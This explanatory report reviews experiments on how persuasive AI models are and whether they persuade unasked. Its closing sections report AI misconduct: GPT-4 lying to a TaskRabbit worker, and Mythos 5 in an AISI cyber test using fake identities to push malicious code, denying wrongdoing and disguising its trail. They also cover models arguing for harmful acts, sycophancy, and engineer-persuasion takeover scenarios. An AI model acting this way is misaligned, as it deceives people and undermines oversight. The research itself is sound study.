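Personal information added less than half a point on average and never more than one point, however the researchers used it. Many people have worried about microtargeting, in which AI would manipulate each voter with a message made for that voter alone. In these experiments, it mattered much less than other changes that need no personal data. However, the models had only a few facts about each participant, and an assistant with years of someone's messages would have more to work with.

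The most persuasive of eight sets of instructions told the model to provide facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Instructions based on campaigners' methods, such as appealing to a person's moral values or asking open questions and listening, were less persuasive than the plain instruction.

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, an automated check rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. The newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when its instructions asked for facts and evidence. The share for GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

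The evidence is against the idea that the models won people over by lying. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that a model asked for more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and use weaker material instead. The false claims would then be a side effect of pressing the model for more claims.

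The researchers also estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. In these conversations the model made about 22 checkable claims, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate.

### Models against expert persuaders

The experiments of 2025 compared models mainly with other models. Hackenburg and colleagues then ran the previously mentioned contest with experts, which involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The paper's original title claimed that AI systems out-persuade expert humans, but the revised version limits the claim to text-based dialogue.

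The human side was strong. Besides randomly chosen lay people, it included the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had a median career experience of about 10,000 conversations. The experts could prepare in advance, and the best could win £1,000. The AI side was made up of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by giving information. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or a model.

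The first three experiments covered ten UK policy questions. In their pooled results, the models shifted opinions 8.2 points more than lay people did and 4.6 points more than the elite debaters did. The canvassers shifted opinions by 6.9 points, and the models shifted them by 5.9 points more than that. The models' average effect in the first two experiments was 13.9 points.

The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of 275 human persuaders, because a few could have outperformed the models without this showing in the averages. The most persuasive, a debater who had received extra coaching, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4 points below the models' average. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

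For the coaching, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions, in which they used a tool to practise against the AI. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. When they argued the same issues again, they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance. They trailed the models in the same experiment by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 points after it.

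In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £820,000 for this charity over seven years. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. Claude persuaded more people to donate, and those who donated also gave more.

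This result answers the objection that models only change what people write on questionnaires. But the participants were giving away small amounts of money they had only just received, and the canvassers, who mostly talk to strangers in their work, had to type instead. The result shows that a model can outdo professionals at fundraising by text, but not that it would raise three times as much on a doorstep.

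### Why the models won

The most obvious difference was speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while a model sent 294 words almost at once. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the models wait about 92 seconds before replying and keep their messages about as long as a debater's. These models only tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7.

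Clark calls the study's results definitive but notes that people can match the models when the models are artificially constrained. Everyone who types already faces those constraints. The models did not need deeper insight into people to win, because they could say far more in the same conversation.

The researchers attribute this to claim density, the number of checkable factual claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation. The models made about 37 claims in a normal conversation and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in claim density accounted for 89% of the differences in average persuasive effect. In the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was also associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

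Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. When the models slowed down, ratings of how strong the models' arguments were and how much participants had learned fell by about 12 points. Ratings of how well participants felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

But claim density is probably not the whole explanation. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies an increase from about three to between four and five. The slowed-down models still made about 12, so they should have won if only the number of claims mattered, but they were no more persuasive than the debaters. People seem to persuade more with each claim, or to have some other strength that partly makes up for their slowness.

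The evidence for claim density is also indirect. Slowing a model down removes claims, but it also shortens and delays the model's messages, so the experiment can't separate the three effects. More claims might persuade because each adds a little, because one is more likely to address something the reader cares about, or because a long list makes a case look strong. Liu and colleagues instead attributed Claude's success in the quiz to its greater use of words of complete certainty, such as "totally". In the contest with experts, however, the models used fewer such words than people did.

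Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, argues that people respond to evidence and argument, which is good news for human rationality. He was writing about earlier studies, but Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes him making the same argument about the contest with experts. This is a fair objection to the idea that AI persuades people by something like hypnosis. People did better out of these conversations than they would have if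 flattery or emotional tricks had worked best. But responding to evidence protects people only if they can tell good evidence from bad, and most people can't check 37 claims in a 15-minute conversation.

Techdirt expects models to become even more persuasive as their knowledge and speed improve, but the gains may come slowly. Roughly tripling the number of claims in a conversation, from 12 to 37, raised persuasion by about 4 points. If that pattern continued, another 4 points would take more than 110 claims, and few people would read them all. These experiments can't rule out that future models could find better claims or a method that doesn't depend on quantity.

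### Arguing people into and out of conspiracy theories

Political opinions depend partly on values, so changing them does not necessarily make anyone less well informed. Conspiracy theories are a clearer test of whether models can make people believe false things. As Liu and colleagues recount, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in a wide range of conspiracy theories, including the claim that the moon landings were faked. The result was encouraging because many people had thought that evidence would almost never change believers' minds.

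Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether models can promote conspiracy theories as well as debunk them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discussed it with a model. Half of the models were instructed to argue against the theory and half to argue for it, and in three of the experiments the models were allowed to lie. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false.

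In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The difference in size between the two effects could have been due to chance. The standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards, had almost the same effects. One participant who was unsure whether the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour went from 49% confidence to 99% in a single conversation.

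The experiments had no control group, so these figures are just the changes from before to after the conversation. Its absence probably matters little, because earlier work found almost no change in people who talked with a model about something else. The participants were also undecided at the start, so the results don't show that a model could convert someone who firmly rejects a theory.

Participants rated the misleading models' arguments as stronger, and their manner as more cooperative, than those of the models that argued against the theory. Participants' trust in AI also rose more after talking to the misleading models. This may be because they had chosen theories they found partly believable, so a model arguing for one was agreeing with them. People suspect that sycophantic models win trust in the same way, and here the model that won it was making things up.

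Truth still had some advantages. Arguing against a theory moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguing in favour. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below where it had started, and the chemtrail believer ended at 10%. Arguing against a theory also changed what participants were willing to share in a mock social media post much more than arguing for it did, which may mean that people are more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe.

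The researchers also instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief in the theory by only 4.6 points, but still lowered it by 11.0. One reason for the smaller increase was that in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not really try, and often ended up arguing against it. When it did try, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out the context, which checking individual claims would not catch.

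In the last experiment, results varied widely among newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theory by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Developers can therefore make a capable model unwilling to spread falsehoods, but most had not done so in early 2026, and a group that trains its own model would have no reason to.

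### How far the results reach

These experiments measured persuasive ability under conditions that suited the models, and some of those conditions would be difficult to reproduce elsewhere.

The participants were paid volunteers. In the contest with experts, they received about £12 an hour, and the conversations on policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. Outside a study, few people would spend that long reading political arguments they hadn't asked a chatbot for. The models' advantage held in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, so it doesn't seem to depend on one unusual kind of participant. But people who would never sign up for such a study might react differently, and no subgroup analysis can include them.

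Communicating by text also favoured the AI models. Most people talk much faster than they type, so a spoken conversation might remove a good part of the gap. The human persuaders also couldn't paste in prepared text or begin typing while they waited for an answer. The researchers set these rules to keep AI-written text out of the human messages, but a real campaigner with prepared arguments could deliver claims more quickly. But hearing and seeing a person may help less than expected. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in writing.

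The stakes were also low. Participants could change their answer about a policy without consequence, and nobody tried to persuade them to quit their job or commit a crime.

Finally, the persuaders and participants were strangers to each other. A friend or a trusted doctor might have easily beaten the models. The experiments also don't resolve Barnes's worry about chatbots that people talk to for months and come to trust.

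## Does the influence last, spread and change what people do?

Most of the opinion change that a model produces in one conversation disappears within months. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had discussed UK policy with a model, a debater or another human persuader. More than two thirds of them (2,782 people) rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points immediately after the conversations to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too little to distinguish from zero.

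The models were still ahead, but by only 1.5 points. They had also kept a larger share of their effect, about 14% compared with 5%. There was some reason to expect the opposite, because a model's long, rapid messages leave people little time to think of counterarguments, and opinions that people adopt without much thought tend to fade sooner. The exact share is uncertain because the models' remaining effect of 1.9 points has a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3, and the researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. The result does weaken the common suspicion that participants in persuasion experiments just say what they think the researchers want to hear, since few people would keep that up for ten months.

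About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, having talked with Claude or a canvasser no longer had a detectable effect on giving. For this follow-up, participants received a new £1 bonus and could again give some of it to Save the Children.

Earlier studies followed up sooner and found that more of the effect remained. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that about a third of the effect remained after a month when Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on American voters. NoypiGeeks, a technology news site, gives a second-hand figure of about half for the UK policy experiments of 2025. Costello, Pennycook and Rand followed up with the former believers in conspiracy theories in their study after two months and found that the change had lasted.

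If people lost two thirds of the effect every month, less than a fifty-thousandth of it would remain after ten months. The 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues found is far more, so persuasion may fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards. This is a guess, because the experiments covered different subjects. Conspiracy theories may also be a special case. Someone who learns why a claim about the moon landings is false may never meet a good argument for it again, whereas anyone with an opinion on taxes or immigration keeps hearing the other side.

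How much it matters that persuasion fades depends on what the persuader wants. A party that needs votes next year will have lost most of the effect by then. But someone who wants an engineer to grant access to a computer system only needs to convince the engineer for a few minutes, and the access may remain after the engineer changes their mind.

### From opinions to actions

Until 2026, nearly all experiments on AI persuasion measured opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on behaviour with 14,779 UK adults. A model talked with each participant for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address,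 and accept emails from the organisation behind the petition.

People who had the persuasive conversations were more likely to sign a petition than the control group, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the first experiment, the conversations also raised the average donation to the organisation by 8 pence. The researchers compared these results with other randomised experiments on petitions and found that the models did about as well as face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, and often better.

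A method's success at changing opinions did not predict its success at getting signatures. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across the first experiment's 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across the second experiment's eight persuasive strategies (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst way to get signatures, raising the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones raised it by 20.6. The most successful instructions, which let the model mix all the methods, raised it by 23.7.

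These correlations compare sets of instructions, not individual people. With only eight sets, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and the strategies differed so little in the signatures they won that there was little variation to predict. The results therefore don't prove that opinions and actions are unrelated, but they do show that researchers cannot simply infer one from the other. Even if claim density explains why models beat debaters at changing opinions, it may not explain what would get someone to act.

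The models also changed opinions mostly among participants who had not supported the cause, while the extra petition signatures came mostly from those who already had. So in the scenarios where a politician or an AI system recruits helpers, the recruiter may not need to convert anyone. It could be enough to find sympathisers and get them to act. But the experiments show this only for acts as small as signing a petition.

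The shopping experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested behaviour when people did not know that anyone was trying to persuade them. The 2,012 participants, all regular readers of e-books, each chose a book from a real catalogue in which the researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants who used an ordinary search page, with sponsored books near the top, chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time. When a chatbot listed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, the figure was 26.8%, a difference that could have been due to chance. When the chatbot was instructed to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the figure was 61.2%.

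Only 22% of that last group noticed any bias. In another group, participants received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label, but 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, which was not a significant reduction. When the chatbot was instructed to be subtle and hide its purpose, it was less persuasive, with 40.7% choosing a sponsored book, but fewer people noticed the bias. A covert persuader may have to give up some influence to avoid detection, though this one still did nearly twice as well as the search page.

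The participants could then exchange the book for a dollar. About a third kept it, whether or not the chatbot had pushed them towards their choice. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, but most people who had kept the book still wanted it. These results are consistent with the chatbot steering people between books they liked about equally. They are weaker evidence about choices in which people know what they want.

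### Candidates and votes

In 2024, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai report that the chatbot raised support for its candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose mainly among the candidate's opponents. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a chatbot that argued for the participant's own choice had little effect.

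The effects reached double digits for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. One likely reason is that voters had heard far less about drug law than about Trump and Harris, so the model had more to tell them about it. If so, persuasion works best on subjects people have thought about least, which may include many technical questions about AI.

Lin and colleagues also ran experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. NoypiGeeks quotes David Rand, the senior author, as saying that about one in ten voters there switched their voting intention, compared with one in twenty-five in the United States. These are stated intentions, and nobody checked how the participants voted. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would occur in a real campaign. They may have been more resistant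 than ordinary voters because they were warned, or less resistant because they had agreed to listen.

Vargiu and Nai consider this effect larger than that of political advertising, which by a realistic estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots and advertising directly in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025). They randomly assigned people to talk with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, watch a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, or receive a placebo. But on average across three political issues, the persuasive effects of the chatbot and the advertisement differed by no more than 0.01 percentage points. Testing both in the same experiment is fairer than comparing results from separate studies. The model dates from early 2025, though, and later ones may be more persuasive. If the result holds,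 a campaign could get the same effect from a short video, which takes much less of a voter's time.

### Reach and skill

Suppose a tenth of a country's adults each have one conversation with a persuasive model, and suppose they respond as the participants in the UK policy experiments did. The country's average opinion then moves by

0.1 × 12.9 ≈ 1.3 points

immediately afterwards, and by

0.1 × 1.9 ≈ 0.2 points

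some months later. In a country of 50 million adults, this would take five million conversations. At 14 minutes each, people would have to give the model more than a million hours of attention.

By the same calculation, better persuaders do not necessarily have more influence. Human persuaders moved the same participants by 7.3 points. If they reached a fifth of the population instead of a tenth, the average would at first move by 0.2 × 7.3 ≈ 1.5 points, slightly more than the models achieved by reaching a tenth.

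Ben Tappin, who worked on the experiments with debaters and canvassers, makes this argument in general terms in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. The most widely seen content on the internet often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An ordinary message with a huge audience will therefore usually have more effect than a highly persuasive one with an ordinary audience. Even if an AI company trained a model to argue much better than any existing one, people could still choose not to listen to it.

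Other evidence supports people who doubt the power of mass persuasion. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) found that political advertising had small effects in 59 randomised experiments, whatever the message, sender or audience. After the 2016 American election, Congress held hearings on whether Russia had swayed voters through social media. Later research found that the Russian material made up a tiny part of what people saw and was not associated with changes in their attitudes or votes. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Nyhan, Pan and colleagues expect that, even with AI, most people will go on reading little political news and lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to bring about at scale.

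The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers a reason for these small effects in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), which argues that people are much less gullible than commonly supposed. They compare a new claim with what they already believe, consider whether its source is competent and means them well, and tend to reject it if it fails these tests. False rumours spread widely, but often among people already inclined to accept them, and most have little effect on behaviour.

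So far, people don't seem to discount an argument when they learn that it comes from a machine, though one might expect them to if Mercier is right. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) found that labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Suspicion of a political opponent does make a difference. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. Those who had first read a warning that it was politically biased argued back more, were less receptive and changed their minds less. People seem to judge a chatbot much as they judge other sources, by whose side they think it is on. That gives them some protection against a chatbot that openly belongs to a rival party, but little against one that seems neutral.

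### Elections so far

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* concludes that generative AI did not have the large disruptive effects on the 2024 elections that many people had expected, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. It attributes the exaggerated expectations partly to people underestimating how hard mass persuasion is.

This counts against the people who made confident predictions about 2024, but it is weaker evidence about later elections. Much of the worry that year was about fake images and mass-produced falsehoods rather than long conversations with voters, and the models were less capable. Small influences are also hard to detect in election results. If a campaign had used chatbots to move average opinion by 0.2 points, no one could have distinguished that from the effects of the economy, the candidates and a year of news.

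The American midterm elections will take place on 3 November 2026, so as of early October there are no results to examine. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public. One of their sources is a case study that a company called Convos published about a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. American campaigns send billions of text messages in each election cycle, and volunteers were using texting platforms to talk with voters before AI could write the messages. Reports that campaigns use AI don't establish that it has an effect, and a company that sells a campaign tool has reason to describe its results favourably.

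If the midterms pass without an obvious disturbance, critics of the fear will probably cite them as they now cite the 2024 elections. A campaign could run a more useful test by choosing at random which voters its chatbot contacts, then comparing turnout between those voters and the rest. American public records show who voted but not whom they voted for, so even this test could measure mobilisation better than persuasion.

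### People who come back every day

Chatbots already have an audience, whereas the argument about reach depends on a persuader having to find one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. These people start the conversations themselves, so a company that wanted to influence them would not have to buy advertising or get past a spam filter. Barnes was worried about this situation when she compared a chatbot's influence to a spouse's.

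Repeated conversations could also make up for the fading. Take the figures from the American election experiment, with an immediate effect of 3 points and a third of it left after a month. If someone has one such conversation every month and each adds another 3 points, the effect after many months approaches

3 + 1 + ⅓ + … = 4.5 points

just after a conversation, and drops to 1.5 points before the next one. With weekly conversations and the same rate of fading, the peak would be about 13 points.

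The weekly figure is probably much too high. The calculation assumes that the tenth conversation is as persuasive as the first, but by then the model would have used its best arguments, and anyone open to them would already have been persuaded. The person would also hear opposing arguments, perhaps from another chatbot. Matthew Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers and commentators have generally assumed that the effects of partisan media add up over repeated exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future research whether repeated conversations with AI sustain the effect, increase it or do neither.

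Even a small effect could be important if constant use kept it from fading. If half of a population used the same assistant and it kept their opinions shifted by one point, the average would move by half a point. That is more than twice what would remain, months later, of the one-off campaign that reached a tenth of the population. But people mostly want help with tasks rather than political arguments, so the company would have to work its influence into answers about other things. The shopping experiments suggest that most users would not notice. However, a single employee or outside researcher who noticed could expose the company, and users can switch to a competitor.

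The argument about reach is therefore convincing for campaigns that have to compete for attention, but less convincing for a company whose product people consult every day. It also matters little if a model persuades its own supervisors, who are few and have to read what it writes as part of their job.

### A forecast about persuasion

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest", which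 the contest with debaters and canvassers might seem to have refuted.

This claim is narrower than saying AI will never out-persuade people. It is about trained persuaders, ideally working together with the help of software, and about getting someone to act against their own interests. The table compares these conditions with those in the main experiments on what models can do.

| Experiment | Trained human persuaders | Teams or tools during the conversation | Action against self-interest |
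|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions on UK policy | Yes | No | No |
| Donations to Save the Children | Yes | No | Slight: giving up part of £1 |
| Quiz with money for right answers | No | No | Yes, when the persuader argued for a wrong answer |
| Real petitions | No human persuaders | No | No |
| Sponsored books | No human persuaders | No | Unclear |

No experiment meets all three conditions. In the donation experiment, the model clearly beat professional persuaders, but a person who gives 20 pence to a children's charity may be doing what they want with the money. The debaters had practised with an AI tool, but they worked alone in the conversations. A team of debaters with a searchable store of arguments might have narrowed the gap.

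The quiz in which Claude competed with paid human persuaders comes closest to showing that a chatbot can persuade people to act against their self-interest. Participants lost money when they followed bad advice, and Claude's bad advice cost them more than a human persuader's did. But the human persuaders had no special training. Participants also believed they were choosing the right answer, so Claude had deceived them about their interests rather than persuaded them to act against interests they understood. Narayanan and Kapoor's wording leaves unclear whether such deception counts. If it does, ordinary fraud counts too, and the fair comparison would be between Claude and professional swindlers.

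Some critics cite GPT-4's success in debates, and suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, as proof that the forecast was wrong. The debates were against ordinary participants and were about opinions. The deaths are a grave reason for concern about vulnerable users, but they cannot show that a chatbot is better than a trained human at leading people to harm themselves. It is also hard to establish how far the chatbot caused any one death.

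The forecast has no deadline, so a future model could still prove it wrong. It also comes closer than most of the experiments to describing what a takeover would require, because an engineer who helped a model escape would risk their career. Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse to lie outside the model, rather than relying on the engineer's resistance alone. Against fraudulent emails, for example, they recommend filters, safer browsers and staff training, because a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. Such measures can limit the damage even when someone has been thoroughly persuaded.

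## Do models try to influence people for ends nobody gave them?

The persuasion experiments showed what models can do when researchers tell them to persuade. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that alignment tests have to establish whether a model actually will misbehave. That question is crucial to scenarios in which a model wins over its supervisors or recruits outsiders without being told to.

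Models sometimes deceive people to finish an assigned task, and training can leave them with habits, such as flattery, that influence people without serving any plan. But none of the cases and experiments below shows a model pursuing an aim of its own from one task to the next, which is what most takeover scenarios assume.

### Deceiving people to finish a task

The best-known early case comes from tests of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, gave the model a task that involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get the puzzle solved. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was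 a robot and should make up an excuse. It replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

The researchers had set the goal, operated the website for the model and given it a fair amount of guidance, but the model seems to have generated the lie on its own. The worker complied but wasn't really harmed, since doing small tasks for strangers was the job.

A much more serious case occurred in July 2026, when AISI was testing how well seven models could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The models worked as agents, carrying out many steps on their own with software tools. They had internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 test runs. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 involved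 Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations can use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, about one in five.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project that had nothing to do with the test. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who approve changes, and created several fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting its change. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one of these identities posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code. When another user called the change malicious, Mythos 5 denied wrongdoing. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name.

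The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it warned that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it had depended on people staying alert, because no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

AISI had set the goal of retrieving the data. It had not told the agent to deceive anyone, but it concedes that it had not prohibited deception either. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that the task was impossible within the intended limits. The mistake is only part of the explanation, since the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

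The incident gives the fear some support, because a model tried on its own initiative to talk an outsider into granting it access, as the recruitment scenario requires. But the attempt failed. Unlike the participants in the persuasion experiments, the maintainer would have put a whole project at risk by agreeing. The maintainer could also inspect the code instead of relying on what strangers said about it. One refusal doesn't show that maintainers in general would refuse.

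The agents had more success with each other. One left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left.

### Will models argue for harmful things when asked?

Incidents like these are too few to show how common a tendency is. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, introduced a test called the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE), which records whether a model tries to persuade and ignores whether it succeeds. No human participants are involved, so researchers can include subjects that would be unethical to try out on people. The test runs as follows:

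1. One model plays a user who hardly believes a claim, with a starting belief between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale.
2. The model under test receives an instruction to convince this user that the claim is true.
3. Other models act as judges and classify each reply as an attempt to persuade, a refusal, or an answer that does neither.

The 600 claims, 100 in each of six categories, range from harmless facts and opinions to controversial views, conspiracy theories, claims that would weaken human control over AI, and calls for plainly harmful acts such as murder and torture.

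All the models argued for the harmless claims. Only Claude 3.5 Haiku and two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, refused to argue for some of the controversial claims or for weakening human control. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to persuade someone to commit the plainly harmful acts in about 30% of cases, and GPT-4o did so in 59%. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for direct help with the same acts, it refused every time. Its developers seem to have trained it more effectively to refuse help with a crime than to refuse to talk someone else into one. After the researchers removed GPT-4o's safeguards through further training, it argued for at least 93% of the acts in every type of harm.

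The judge was a reasonable substitute for a person, agreeing with the majority of three human raters on 84% of a sample of messages. When other models served as judge and user, GPT-4o's rate on the harmful acts stayed between 56% and 74%.

Kowal and colleagues describe what they measured as propensity, but obedience is a better word, because the models had instructions to persuade. The results are therefore most relevant to scenarios in which a government or a terrorist group uses a willing model. Kowal and colleagues also acknowledge that a model which argues against human control on request is very different from one that secretly builds a user's trust over a long time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may refuse more often, as GPT-5.2 did when researchers told it to promote conspiracy theories.

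### Will they do it unasked?

*Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) used the same 600 claims without the instruction to persuade, and tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download and modify. The model still tried to convince the doubting user of 91% of the harmless facts, 78% of the controversial claims and about a quarter of the conspiracy theories. It did not argue for any of the plainly harmful acts. So unrequested persuasion is common, though someone who doubts an established fact may welcome the correction.

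They then tried to make the model more inclined to persuade. They first used steering, which means finding a pattern of internal activity that goes with a trait and strengthening it while the model is running. Steering the model towards "evil", sycophancy and making things up led it to display those traits, but did not consistently increase its attempts to persuade, which fell slightly in several categories. Even strengthening a pattern extracted from examples of persuasion made little difference.

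Their second method, further training on new examples, changed the model's behaviour much more. They trained one version on stereotypically evil answers to users' questions, and another on about a thousand arguments about harmless topics, with all the deceptive ones removed. The table shows how often each version argued for the claim without being told to.

| Type of claim | Original model | After harmless persuasion examples | After "evil" examples |
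|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Weakening human control over AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

The "evil" version also nearly stopped arguing for harmless facts, dropping from 91% to 6%. It now tended to argue for false or harmful claims and against true ones, so it had not simply become more argumentative.

The results for the version trained on harmless arguments are more worrying, because a company could easily produce such a model by accident while building a shopping or fundraising assistant, but they are also less certain. A rise from 0 to 4 claims out of 100 could be due to chance. The rise for conspiracy theories is too large for that, but the test counts only arguments in favour of a claim. Chang and colleagues found that the original model tended to give balanced answers, while the retrained one often took a firm position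 for or against. The retrained model may have learned to take sides rather than to favour conspiracy theories, and the table would not show the times it argued against them.

These results all come from one small model, and no human raters checked the judge's decisions in this version of the test. If larger models react the same way, unrequested persuasion most likely comes from a habit that developers taught their model for another purpose.

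### Flattery and attachment

The best-documented behaviour of this kind is flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and believed that this had weakened other signals that kept sycophancy in check. Nobody had asked for flattery, but OpenAI had set the goal of pleasing users, and flattery was an easy way to reach it.

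Some users became strongly attached to the same model, GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and some said it felt like losing a friend. Within days the company made GPT-4o available again to paying customers. There is no sign that the model planned or sought this. But the protests kept a system running after its developer had decided to retire it, an outcome that a model with aims of its own might try to bring about.

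OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after a reprieve of about six months. By the company's own count, only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Its most devoted users had only delayed the removal. A model that a large share of the public loved, or that companies depended on, would be harder to withdraw.

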